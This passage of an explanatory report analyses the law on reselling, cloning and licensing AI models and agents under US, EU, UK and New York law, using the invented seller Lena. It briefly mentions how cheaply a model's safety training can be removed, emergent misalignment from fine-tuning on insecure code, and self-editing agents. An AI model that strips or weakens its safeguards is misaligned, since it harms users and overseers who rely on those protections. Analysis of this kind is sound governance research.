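Owning a digital copy does not give someone the right to resell it over the internet. ReDigi ran a marketplace for used iTunes songs. Its software moved each song to ReDigi's server in small blocks, deleting each block from the seller's computer so that the whole song never existed in two places. In *Capitol Records v ReDigi* (2018), the federal appeals court in New York held that this was still copying, because the song ended up on a new physical object, the server's disk. The first sale doctrine limits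 the copyright holder's right to control distribution but does not permit reproduction, even if the number of copies stays the same.

Moving an OpenClaw agent to a buyer's server is a less careful version of the same process, since the original files stay in place until the seller deletes them. An American who owns a copy could instead sell the computer that holds it. The Hugging Face researcher who ran OpenClaw on a small Jetson computer could do this, but the blogger who bought Felix could not because he used a rented server.

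### Bowman v Monsanto: a product that makes copies

Vernon Bowman, a farmer in Indiana, bought cheap soybeans from a grain elevator and planted them. Most carried Monsanto's patented gene for resistance to a weedkiller. He sprayed the crop with the weedkiller, saved seed from the plants that survived, and replanted it year after year. Bowman argued that Monsanto's rights had ended with the first sale, and that soybeans naturally sprout.

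In Bowman v. Monsanto (2013), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that patent exhaustion let a farmer eat patented soybeans, feed them to animals or resell them, but not grow new ones. Otherwise, a patent on seeds would be worth little after the first sale. Rights in an agent would likewise be worth little if every buyer could sell clones of it, which ERC-7857's example code allows.

*Bowman* is a patent case, and most agents on sale are probably not patented, but its reasoning matches the copyright rulings and it concerns a product that seems to copy itself. The court said that Bowman, not the bean, controlled the reproduction. It left open cases in which copying happens outside the buyer's control or is a necessary but incidental step in using the product. An agent's nightly backup might fall into the second group. An owner who sets up an agent to sell its own offspring, as in Spore.fun,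 would have trouble arguing that the copying was outside their control.

### Rented access

None of these rulings gives someone who rents an agent a right to resell it. *UsedSoft* requires a permanent right to use the copy, and a subscriber whose agent runs on the supplier's machines has no copy to sell. The supplier's terms determine whether the subscriber can transfer the account.

Buying a copy of a program doesn't give the buyer the right to rent it out. Both EU and US law let a program's copyright holder control commercial rental of a copy after it is sold. A firm that bought a copy of a software agent and rented it to a different customer each month would need the copyright holder's permission, even if it could lawfully resell the copy.

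Sellers who dislike resale can therefore easily avoid it by no longer selling copies. Their customers may then lose the agent if the supplier closes or raises the price.

### Whether anyone owns copyright in weights

The copyright rulings depend on somebody owning copyright in the product, which is uncertain for model weights. EU law protects an author's own intellectual creation, and US law requires a human author. Engineers choose a model's design and training data, but an algorithm sets the weights. A maker who carefully picks 30 pictures to train an adapter has a better claim to creative choice than one who trains on everything available, though those choices may be reflected only in the collection of pictures and not in the adapter's weights. Money spent on training does not strengthen the claim in the United States, where effort alone does not create copyright.

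If copyright does not protect weights, exhaustion is irrelevant, and anyone who lawfully has the file could sell as many copies as they liked unless a contract or some other right prevented it. Trade secret law can protect weights that a company keeps secret, as Anthropic does with Claude's, but it offers little help to a company that has published its weights.

Text packages raise a similar problem. Copyright covers the instructions that Eliason wrote, but under US law it may not cover the changes that Felix makes each night, even if Eliason reverses the bad ones. A buyer would struggle to tell which lines they may copy.

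### Whether a model contains other people's work

A seller also needs to know whether the weights include protected works from the training data. If they do, the seller cannot rely on exhaustion for those works, because their owners never sold the copies in the weights. Courts in London and Munich gave apparently opposite answers in November 2025 on whether weights include such works.

Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, which many model makers on Civitai use as a base model. Getty first claimed that Stability had copied its pictures during training. It dropped that claim because it could not show that the training took place in the United Kingdom, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*. This left a claim for secondary infringement, which means dealing in infringing copies that someone else may have made. Getty argued that the model itself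 was an infringing copy and that Stability had imported and distributed it.

The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an intangible file can be an "article" under the relevant law. But she held that an infringing copy must actually be a copy, and that Stable Diffusion's weights had never stored any of Getty's pictures. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal* points out that Getty had argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright, not because the weights stored its pictures.

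GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. The court ruled that a model that has memorised lyrics contains a reproduction of them. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, it was enough that simple prompts could extract a largely faithful text, even though the model stored the text as probabilities. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that the EU exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of the training data but not the training itself.

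TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* criticizes the evidence. One output matched 25 consecutive words of a song, another just over 70, and some as few as 15. The criticism has some force for the shortest matches, which could be coincidences or common phrases, but less for 70 words in the right order. The court's reasoning on storage also seems sound, since a compressed file is still a copy even though nobody can read it without a program.

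The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. GEMA argued that the model contained its lyrics and submitted outputs as evidence, whereas Getty's argument did not require the model to contain its pictures. If an English court saw evidence that a model had memorised pictures, it could find that the model is an infringing copy and still follow Smith's definition.

The same Munich chamber ruled for GEMA again in July 2026, against the music generator Suno. DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO* reports that the court found copies of the songs both in the model in Germany and in its outputs. According to Conventus Law, GEMA entered only the lyrics, a style and a title, and repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times. Repeating a prompt can reveal rare copying. If a prompt reproduced a song once in 100 attempts on average, 176 attempts would have an 83% chance of reproducing it at least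 once. But a model that reproduces songs so rarely may do little harm to the songwriter.

### The appeals, and what they mean for sellers

None of the three rulings is final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the OpenAI case as pending before Munich's Higher Regional Court. Suno was considering an appeal when dpa-AFX's *Münchner Gericht schützt Musiker gegen KI-Nutzung* reported the ruling in its case. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the hearing is scheduled for November 2026.

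If Getty wins, liability will depend partly on how a model is sold. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the weights enter the United Kingdom only when someone downloads them. The online version runs on servers abroad, so it would presumably not infringe. A British maker who sold adapted copies of Stable Diffusion could then be liable if the maker knew or had reason to believe the copies infringed, while a foreign company that rented out the same model might not be liable.

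Copyright liability is harder to avoid in Germany, at least for a company with servers there, because the Munich court treats the memorised songs as copies wherever the weights are stored. On that view, each clone of the model contains another unlicensed copy of the songs. Someone who sells an adapter without its base model would be in a better position, unless the adapter itself contained memorised material. Someone who sells only a package of instructions avoids this problem because they distribute no weights.

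The Court of Justice may settle part of the disagreement in *Like Company v Google*. The case concerns a chatbot's use of news articles, but the referring Hungarian court also asked about training. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the court not to answer the training questions because there was no evidence that Google had trained its models on the articles. He still gave his view, partly provisional, that training involves copying but that the exception for text and data mining generally permits it unless the owner has opted out. The opinion does not bind the court (Society for Computers and Law, *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*).

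Even if the court agrees with him, sellers will still have a problem, because the exception permits copying for data mining but not distribution to the public. A developer might therefore be allowed to train a model that memorises a song but not to sell copies of the model.

### How licences follow a model

Because the law is unsettled, most developers rely on licences. An open-weight licence lets people use and change a model on certain conditions, and often requires them to impose the same conditions on anyone who receives a derivative. Meta's Llama 3 licence, for example, requires redistributors to include a copy of the agreement and to put "Llama 3" at the start of a derivative model's name.

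The legal force of these conditions depends on whether copyright protects the weights. If it does, every later user needs permission to copy the file, and Meta gives that permission only under its conditions. If it does not, Meta has a contract with people who accepted its terms, but probably no claim against someone who got the file elsewhere without accepting them.

A website can enforce the conditions without resolving this question. Hugging Face removed a fine-tuned model that imitated China's leader, Xi Jinping, singing. Gorwa and Veale report that its staff said the model's political purpose violated a clause in the licence of one component. Websites can therefore enforce a condition against a derivative model, though they could use the same method to remove political satire.

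*Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire* (Duan, 2025) argues that the licences in use do not suit chains of derivative models. The study mapped the links between models on Hugging Face, which then hosted 1.4 million. Half of the links were fine-tunes, 33% adapters, 10% quantised copies and 4% merges. Because adapters take little compute to train, many people create new links, and few of these people are likely to have a lawyer.

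Duan identifies three problems:

- **Mismatch.** Makers use licences written for software or creative works, which do not say clearly what counts as a derivative of a model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the possible meanings range from a fine-tuned copy to a model trained on another model's answers.
- **Proliferation.** Developers write their own licences, so a maker who combines several models has to read several sets of unfamiliar terms.
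- **Conflict.** Two licences can make demands that nobody can meet at once. The GPL, a common software licence, forbids anyone to add further restrictions when passing on a derivative. Llama 3's licence requires certain restrictions. Someone who merges a model under each can experiment with the result in private but has no clear way to distribute it lawfully.

Some rules on using a model do not appear in its licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found that Qwen, a family of Chinese models, mostly uses the permissive Apache 2.0 licence but has a separate usage policy that its model cards do not mention.

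### One chain, step by step

Llama 3's licence also forbids using the model or its outputs "to improve any other large language model". Suppose three makers, Ada, Ben and Cara, work as follows.

| Maker | What the maker does | Licence on the page | What the page leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Releases Llama 3 | Llama 3 licence | Nothing relevant |
| Ada | Fine-tunes Llama 3 for bookkeeping | Apache 2.0 | Meta's conditions |
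| Ben | Has Ada's model write 10,000 examples and trains a Qwen model on them | Apache 2.0 | The source of the examples |
| Cara | Quantises Ben's model and sells it to 200 firms as part of an agent | Her own terms | Any link to Llama |

Ada was free to fine-tune Llama 3 and share the result, but she had to keep Meta's conditions. She can license her own changes under Apache 2.0, but they are useless without Llama 3's weights, which she has no right to release under that licence. Meta could end her licence or sue her for breach of contract.

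Ben read Ada's page and reasonably believed that he could do almost anything with her model. If copyright protects Llama's weights, he needed permission to run them, and Ada could not give him more permission than she had. His good faith would not be a defence to infringement, though it might reduce what he had to pay. If copyright does not protect the weights, he has probably done nothing wrong, because he never agreed to Meta's terms.

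Cara is in an even better position, because her file contains Qwen's weights and no copy of Llama's. Meta would have to argue that a model trained on Llama's answers is a derivative of Llama, which would stretch the usual meaning of "derivative". But a cautious customer might ask her to guarantee that nobody upstream has a claim. She could not honestly give that guarantee without knowing where Ben got his examples, and Hugging Face's family tree for her model would show only Qwen.

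She is unlikely to find the answer on Ben's page. According to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data in the site's metadata. The paper advises developers to treat a missing declaration as a risk in itself. That advice is sensible for a bank but of little use to a small seller, who would have to reject more than nine in ten models.

Ada's mistake is common, including outside the model sites. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the developer replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence. A prototype tool described in the paper, which encodes almost 200 licence clauses, could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts it found in applications, so most of these conflicts have a fairly simple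 remedy. But the tool can work only from what makers declare, so it would not detect Ben's use of Llama.

Duan proposes ModelGo, a set of standard licences written for models. A maker chooses from options such as requiring attribution, barring commercial use, barring derivatives or requiring later versions to keep the same terms. This would make conditions easier to read and compare, but it would not change the terms of models already in circulation. Unless large developers adopt the set, it would just add a few more licences to those already in use.

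### Fine-tuning without receiving the weights

A developer that wants more control than a licence provides can keep the weights. In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples, the developer trains the model on its own machines, and the customer gets access to the result. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o this way in their study of insecure code and never held the modified weights.

The customer has paid for the training and supplied the data, but has no copy to resell, clone or take to another company. The developer never delivered a copy, so exhaustion does not arise. The customer may be able to sell access through their own app if the developer's terms allow it, and can sell the training examples if they own the rights in them. A buyer could use the examples to fine-tune a different model, though that model might behave differently.

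This arrangement keeps conditions from being lost along the chain, because customers do not have the file and cannot relabel it. It also lets the developer decide how long the product remains available. If the developer retires the base model, the fine-tuned version stops working, and the customer has to pay to repeat the training on another model.

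## Who answers for a model after it is sold: European Union law and New York's RAISE Act

A licence governs what people may do with a model, but legislation determines who has to test and document it, and who pays if it hurts someone. In the European Union, the main laws are the AI Act, the Product Liability Directive and data protection law. Lawmakers did not write any of them with the resale of agents in mind, so this section follows one invented seller through all three to show how they might apply.

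Lena, a developer in Lisbon, starts from an open-weight language model that a large company trained with 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. She fine-tunes it on fitness advice, which takes 10²⁰ operations, and builds an agent called CoachDesk that answers gym members' questions and writes training plans. From January 2027 she sells 300 copies at €400 each, €120,000 in total. Buyers receive the weights, the instructions and the software that runs them. One buyer, a gym chain, puts its own name on its copy and later uses it to rank applicants for trainer jobs.

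### Placing an agent on the market

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the "provider". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definitions now in force. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Placing on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Lena becomes a provider with her first sale, and would even if she lived in Texas, because the Act covers providers anywhere who sell into the EU.

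Eliason's position is less clear, because he sells text. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, and a folder of text can't do that until a buyer connects it to a model. A European buyer who connects it for their own business may become the provider, since "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. Eliason would then be only the supplier of a component.

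A provider's duties depend mainly on what the system is for. CoachDesk is probably not "high-risk", the Act's label for systems used in sensitive fields such as hiring, credit and education. Lena's main duties are to make sure gym members know they are dealing with an AI and to mark the text it generates so that other programs can recognise it as AI-generated. These transparency duties began to apply on August 2, 2026, although providers with systems already on the market had until December 2 to start marking. She also has to take steps to help her staff understand AI. The Act's outright bans apply to everyone. They include a new ban on systems that make abusive sexual images, which the next section covers.

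The provider defines the system's purpose, including through its advertising. If Lena's sales page also recommended CoachDesk for ranking job applicants, she would be selling a high-risk system. Once the high-risk rules apply, she would have to manage its risks, document its design, allow for human oversight and assess whether it complies before selling it.

### When a buyer becomes the provider

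Under Article 25, someone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system if they

- put their own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modify such a system, and it remains high-risk
- change the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The gym chain becomes a provider under this article when it starts using CoachDesk to rank job applicants, and Lena is then no longer the provider of that copy. Rebranding the agent does not by itself make the chain a provider, because the agent is not yet high-risk.

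A modification is substantial if the initial assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance, or if it changes the purpose the provider had assessed. The Act does not count changes the provider planned for in that assessment, which matters for agents that edit themselves. A provider could plan for an agent to add new facts to its memory, but it would be much harder to plan for an agent like Felix, which picks something new to change every night.

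In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the first provider to give the new one technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and provide access for testing. A provider that has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one does not have these duties.

Most sellers will presumably add a sentence to that effect. This would be fair in Lena's case, since she never offered to supply a hiring tool and cannot vouch for one. However, it would leave the chain responsible for a system it cannot properly document. The rule will have worked if the chain buys a tool made for hiring instead, but if it goes ahead anyway, the applicants bear the risk.

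Another paragraph of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies its model, tools or components. Anyone who publishes a component under an open-source licence is exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. On its face, this means the company behind Lena's base model would need an agreement with every firm that builds a high-risk system on it, including firms it has never heard of. Standard terms attached to the download might be enough.

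### Dates, copies and fines

None of Article 25 applies yet. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws. Until the December 2027 date, the chain can rank applicants without a provider's duties under the Act, though employment and discrimination laws still apply.

The transitional rule benefits anyone who sells copies. If a provider has lawfully placed a single unit of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling units of the same type and model with no new obligations until the design changes significantly. One copy of a hiring agent sold in November 2027 could thus exempt 1,000 identical copies sold in 2029. It is an open question whether a new rule in an agent's instructions counts as a change to its design. Sellers will have a reason to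 argue that it does not, and to leave old agents unimproved so that they keep the exemption.

The maximum fine for most breaches of provider duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and for small firms it is whichever is lower. Lena's maximum is €3,600, which is 3% of her turnover. This limit protects small sellers from ruinous fines, but a seller of her size who expects an inspection once in 20 years would risk an average of €180 a year in fines by ignoring the rules.

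Authorities can also order a recall, which the Act defines as getting a system back, taking it out of service or disabling it. Lena would have to write to 300 gyms, because she cannot disable files on their computers.

### Open-source agents and the effect of charging money

The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, except high-risk systems and those subject to its bans or transparency duties. According to the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, a component loses this exemption if its maker charges for it or otherwise earns money from it, such as by selling support. Uploading it to an open repository does not count as earning money. The recitals also make an exception for transactions between microenterprises, firms with fewer than ten staff and at most €2 million in turnover or assets. If Lena and an independent gym are both that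 small, she might keep the exemption despite the sale.

The exemption would make little difference to her, however, because it does not lift the transparency duties, and few other duties apply to an ordinary system. Giving CoachDesk away under an open licence would mainly free her from the duty to support her staff's understanding of AI.

Whether a developer charges matters more for models. Providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a developer loses this exemption if it requires payment for commercial use, or if it collects personal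 data in return for access for any reason other than security. A developer that requires a name and employer for a free download could therefore lose the exemption, as if it had sold the model.

### The one-third rule

Lena also has to know whether fine-tuning a model made her the provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. Someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

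For Lena's base model the line is

(3 × 10²⁴) / 3 = 10²⁴ operations.

Her fine-tune took 10²⁰ operations, or 0.01% of that. If she rents a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for €2 an hour, her fine-tune costs about €140, while reaching the line would cost about €1.4 million. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below the line.

According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a person uses a substitute figure if they do not know, and cannot estimate, how much compute the original developer used.

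| Base model | Line, in operations | Share of the line that Lena's fine-tune reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a known 3 × 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁴ | 0.01% |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 0.3% |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.003% |

A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification. But if the base model poses systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The threshold applies only to outsiders. Anything the original developer later does to its own model, including fine-tuning, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025).

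Lena could still end up with a model provider's duties without training anything. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the original developer keeps the model duties when someone else builds the model into a product, unless the developer has explicitly excluded the EU market. If it has, the duties can fall on whoever brings a product containing the model into the EU. Lena would then have to document a training run she knows almost nothing about, so she should check the base model's terms before she starts.

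The one-third rule is easy to apply and doesn't affect hobbyists, but compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a study of techniques for improving models after training. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Removing a model's safety training is also cheap, and the emergent misalignment experiments needed only 6,000 examples.

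A rule set at 33% will therefore miss nearly all the modifications that make a model more dangerous. It may also miss long chains of modifications. If five makers modified a model in turn, each using 30% of the original compute, they would together use one and a half times as much as the original developer, but none would reach the threshold. The Commission describes the threshold as indicative, so it could adopt another test without changing the Act.

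### Compensation for injuries

The AI Act provides no compensation, but the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, lets injured people claim damages for defective products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026. Each member state has to put it into national law. The 1985 directive still covers older products, and lawyers long disputed whether it covered downloaded software. The new directive settles that by listing software as a product.

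Suppose CoachDesk writes a plan for a gym member who has told it about his bad back, and he is injured by following the plan. He can claim compensation from Lena without showing that she was careless, but he has to show that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused his injury. Lena's terms of sale cannot exclude this liability.

She is also liable for defects in the base model, because she made it part of her product. The member could also claim from the base model's developer, but the directive does not cover free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A university group that shares a model for research would probably be exempt, and the member could then sue only Lena. A company that gives its model away to attract customers to its paid services has a weaker claim to the exemption.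 Supplying software for a price counts as commercial, and so does supplying it in return for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only for purposes such as improving security.

The directive makes it easier for people harmed by an agent to prove their case. A court can order Lena to disclose evidence, such as her test results, and will presume a defect if she refuses. It can also presume that the agent was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

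Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of data not used for work. A gym whose agent emailed the wrong prices to every member could not claim. The directive also does not cover stolen money or leaked secrets by themselves, so it would offer little to most victims of ClawHub's password thieves. They would have to rely on their contract, ordinary negligence law or data protection law.

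Text packages may fall outside the directive. Its recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, and a seller could argue that a file of instructions for an agent is information too. Instructions that directly control a program probably count as part of the software, but courts have yet to decide.

### Modifiers and platforms

The gym chain counts as a manufacturer because it presents CoachDesk as its own product. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others also counts as a manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no test for this, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment and creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

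Modifiers can defend themselves by proving that the defect lies in a part they did not affect. This is easier to prove for a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag than for a fine-tuned model, because training a model on one subject can change its answers on others. Someone who bought CoachDesk, fine-tuned it on recipes and resold it could not easily prove that the recipes had nothing to do with a dangerous exercise plan. Someone who had edited only a text file could prove this more easily, by running the agent with and without the edit.

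Lena does not escape liability just because the agent changed itself. Under the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

An online shop where consumers buy from traders can also be liable, but only if it gives the average consumer the impression that it, or a trader under its control, is the seller. Even then, it avoids liability if it names a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request. A shop that sells Lena's agent under her name and address is therefore unlikely to be liable. The risk is greater if the shop sells a kit by "Marco (AI agent)" as if the kit were its own, because it may have no company or supplier to name.

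Lena's main practical problem is the size of a claim. If a serious injury costs €200,000 and each copy has a one in 10,000 chance of causing one in a year, her expected cost for 300 copies is €6,000 a year, or €20 a copy. She could add that to the price and buy insurance. But any fault would be in all 300 copies, so an insurer would have to allow for dozens of injuries from the same bad advice. It would probably insist on seeing her tests, which would do more for safety than the AI Act's maximum fine.

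### Models trained on unlawfully collected data

The company that trained Lena's base model may have broken data protection law by collecting personal data it had no right to use. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considered how such a breach affects someone who acquires the model. The board adopted the opinion in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request.

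Data protection law applies to the weights only if they contain personal data. The board found that weights are not always anonymous, even though they are just numbers. It considers a model anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training data from the model, and very unlikely that users could obtain such data through their questions, even by accident. Authorities have to judge this case by case. A model trained to imitate a particular person's voice is clearly not anonymous. The same reasoning should apply to Civitai's models of celebrities and to a duplicate of a named insurance assessor.

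The board distinguished three situations.

| Who uses the model after unlawful training | Personal data still in the model? | Effect on later use |
|---|---|---|
| The developer that trained it | Yes | Depends on the case, including whether training and later use have separate purposes |
| Another company | Yes | The company must make an appropriate assessment of whether the training was lawful |
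| Either | No, the model is now anonymous | The earlier breach does not make later use unlawful |

Lena is in the second row unless she can show that the model is anonymous. The assessment must consider where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach. How thorough it must be depends partly on the risk to the people whose data are in the model. Lena could read the documentation, search for rulings against the developer, check whether the model recites private details about people, and record what she finds. She may find very little, since few models on Hugging Face declare their training data.

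Each gym that runs the weights processes the same data and has the same duty to assess them, but 300 gyms cannot sensibly repeat the work. Lena could do the assessment once and give every buyer a copy. The assessment would be a good selling point, and an honest seller could provide it much more easily than a dishonest one. However, the gyms could not rely on it blindly. The board took a similar view of the AI Act's declaration of conformity, in which the provider of a high-risk system states that the system complies with data protection law. Authorities can take the declaration into account, but it does not prove compliance.

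The rule in the third row could encourage abuse. A developer could collect data unlawfully, train a model on it, make the model anonymous and sell it to customers who would not be punished for the breach. The authorities could still punish the developer, but that threat is weaker if the company has already sold the model and closed. The opposite rule, however, would punish buyers for a breach that no longer exposes anyone's data.

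This uncertainty doesn't apply to an agent's memory files, where anyone can read clients' names. Lena also needs a lawful basis for her own training data. If she fine-tuned CoachDesk on real gym members' messages without one, she would pass the problem on to her buyers.

### The transfer clause that New York dropped

New York's legislature tried a simpler rule in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which applies to developers of the largest models. Under an earlier version of the bill from the New York State Senate, a developer who transferred all intellectual property rights in such a model, including the right to resell it, and kept none would also transfer its duties to the buyer, who would become the "large developer". According to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*, the clause was still in the bill when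 it went to Governor Kathy Hochul.

Amendments to the act have since removed the transfer clause. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amendments, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeal the original article and replace it with one that takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that they bring the act into line with a similar law in California.

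The RAISE Act will not affect Lena, even if she sells to gyms in Manhattan, because it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and hers used about 3% of that. The heaviest duties fall on developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework. All developers of covered models must report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours.

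The missing clause would matter if a developer of that size failed and sold its assets. Suppose a company called Orion trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, sells every right in it to an investment firm called Vega and then closes. The original clause would have passed Orion's duties to Vega. The new article defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained such a model or begun to train one. Vega has done neither, so on a natural reading it can sell copies to anyone without publishing a framework or reporting an incident. If Vega bought Orion itself instead of its assets, Orion would still exist and would still be the developer, so a buyer who wanted to avoid the act would prefer to buy the assets.

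One provision requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and to renew it whenever the ownership of a model changes. The article does not specify whether the old or the new owner must renew it. It also allows a penalty of $1,000 a day against "any person" who operates a large frontier model without the required statement. The office could try to use that wording against Vega, but Vega would reply that only a large developer has to file. The office can make rules to carry out the article, but its legal case for using them to widen the definition of a developer would be weak.

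The original clause had flaws too. It applied only if the seller kept no rights, so Orion could have kept Vega free of the duties by retaining a small licence. Orion would then have remained subject to the duties itself, so somebody would always have been responsible. The clause also would not have covered the sale of copies.

### Rules for people who modify models

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, consider more general solutions: rules for "downstream developers", rules for the companies whose models these developers modify, and guidance or liability law in place of new regulation. Their term "downstream developer" covers anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another company's model, including by adding instructions and tools, so both Lena and Eliason qualify.

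Rules for downstream developers would let a regulator act directly against someone who makes a model dangerous. Lena might have to register, update the base model's documentation to show what she changed, and avoid training on material about biological or chemical weapons. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* looks for parallels in other industries, including aviation, where a firm that alters a certified aircraft seeks approval for the alteration without recertifying the whole aircraft.

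A serious objection to strict rules is that compliance costs burden small firms most, so the rules could drive them out and leave the market to large companies. If registration and testing cost €2,000, Lena would spend 1.7% of her revenue on them. A seller as small as ClawAgora would have to close or ignore the law.

Williams and colleagues expect some developers to ignore it because they cannot afford to comply or do not expect anyone to check. A hundred inspectors who each reviewed one model a week would need almost 580 years to get through the 3 million models on Hugging Face. A regulator would start with the most popular models, but a model with few users can still be dangerous. Even downstream developers who try to comply may fail, because they know little about the base model and can weaken its safety training without noticing.

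Rules for the original developers would apply to far fewer companies, most of which have money and expertise. A developer that offers fine-tuning on its own machines could check who its customers are, block some kinds of training data and watch for abuse. Many already claim to do some of this. But the regulator would have no power over a customer who got around the controls, and a developer could set up a subsidiary to do training that the rules forbade it to do itself. Developers might also forbid useful modifications out of caution, or store their customers' conversations for long periods.

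Most of these controls are impractical for open-weight models, since the developer never learns that Lena exists. Testing before release would still work. The developer could fine-tune the model on a range of ordinary and harmful data, check how this affects its safety training, and publish the results. One set of tests would help every later seller, though the developer could not anticipate everything they might do.

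Relying on guidance and liability law avoids both problems, but many small sellers would not read the guidance, and court cases come after the harm. Victims also struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model. Williams and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could help by presuming that the developer is responsible. The revised Product Liability Directive contains presumptions of defect and causation, though not for business losses.

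They recommend starting with voluntary guidance and rules for the original developers, while governments watch for harm from modified models. When they wrote, they found surprisingly few verified cases of such harm, partly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused it. If the evidence grew, they would regulate only those who modify a model that is already subject to regulation and who either

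- knowingly make significant changes to its safeguards, or
- have some other reason to believe that the modification could create an unacceptable risk.

These developers would have to register and show that they had not raised the risk too far or had brought it back under control.

This narrow rule would target people who deliberately remove safeguards and spare almost everyone in the markets for agents and image models. It would not catch a seller who damages safeguards by accident, unless the seller had been put on notice. Williams and colleagues suggest that a warning from the original developer could be enough. A warning that named particular kinds of training data would be useful to someone like Lena. But a developer that wanted to shift responsibility could warn that any fine-tuning may be dangerous, which would put every customer on notice. A regulator would have to review the warnings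 too, or the rule would soon cover everyone.

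## Bans, export controls and deletion orders

Product rules such as the AI Act allow most models to be sold and regulate their sellers. Governments have also tried to control the copies themselves. The United Kingdom and the EU ban models that produce certain images, and China regulates the companies that host humanlike agents. The United States briefly planned to require licenses to export the largest models' weights, and its Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete models built on improperly obtained data.

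### The British offence covers possession

Section 72 of the United Kingdom's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", which is a thing made or adapted for creating sexual abuse images of children. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so the offence covers a complete model, an adapter without its base model and a website that rents out access. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

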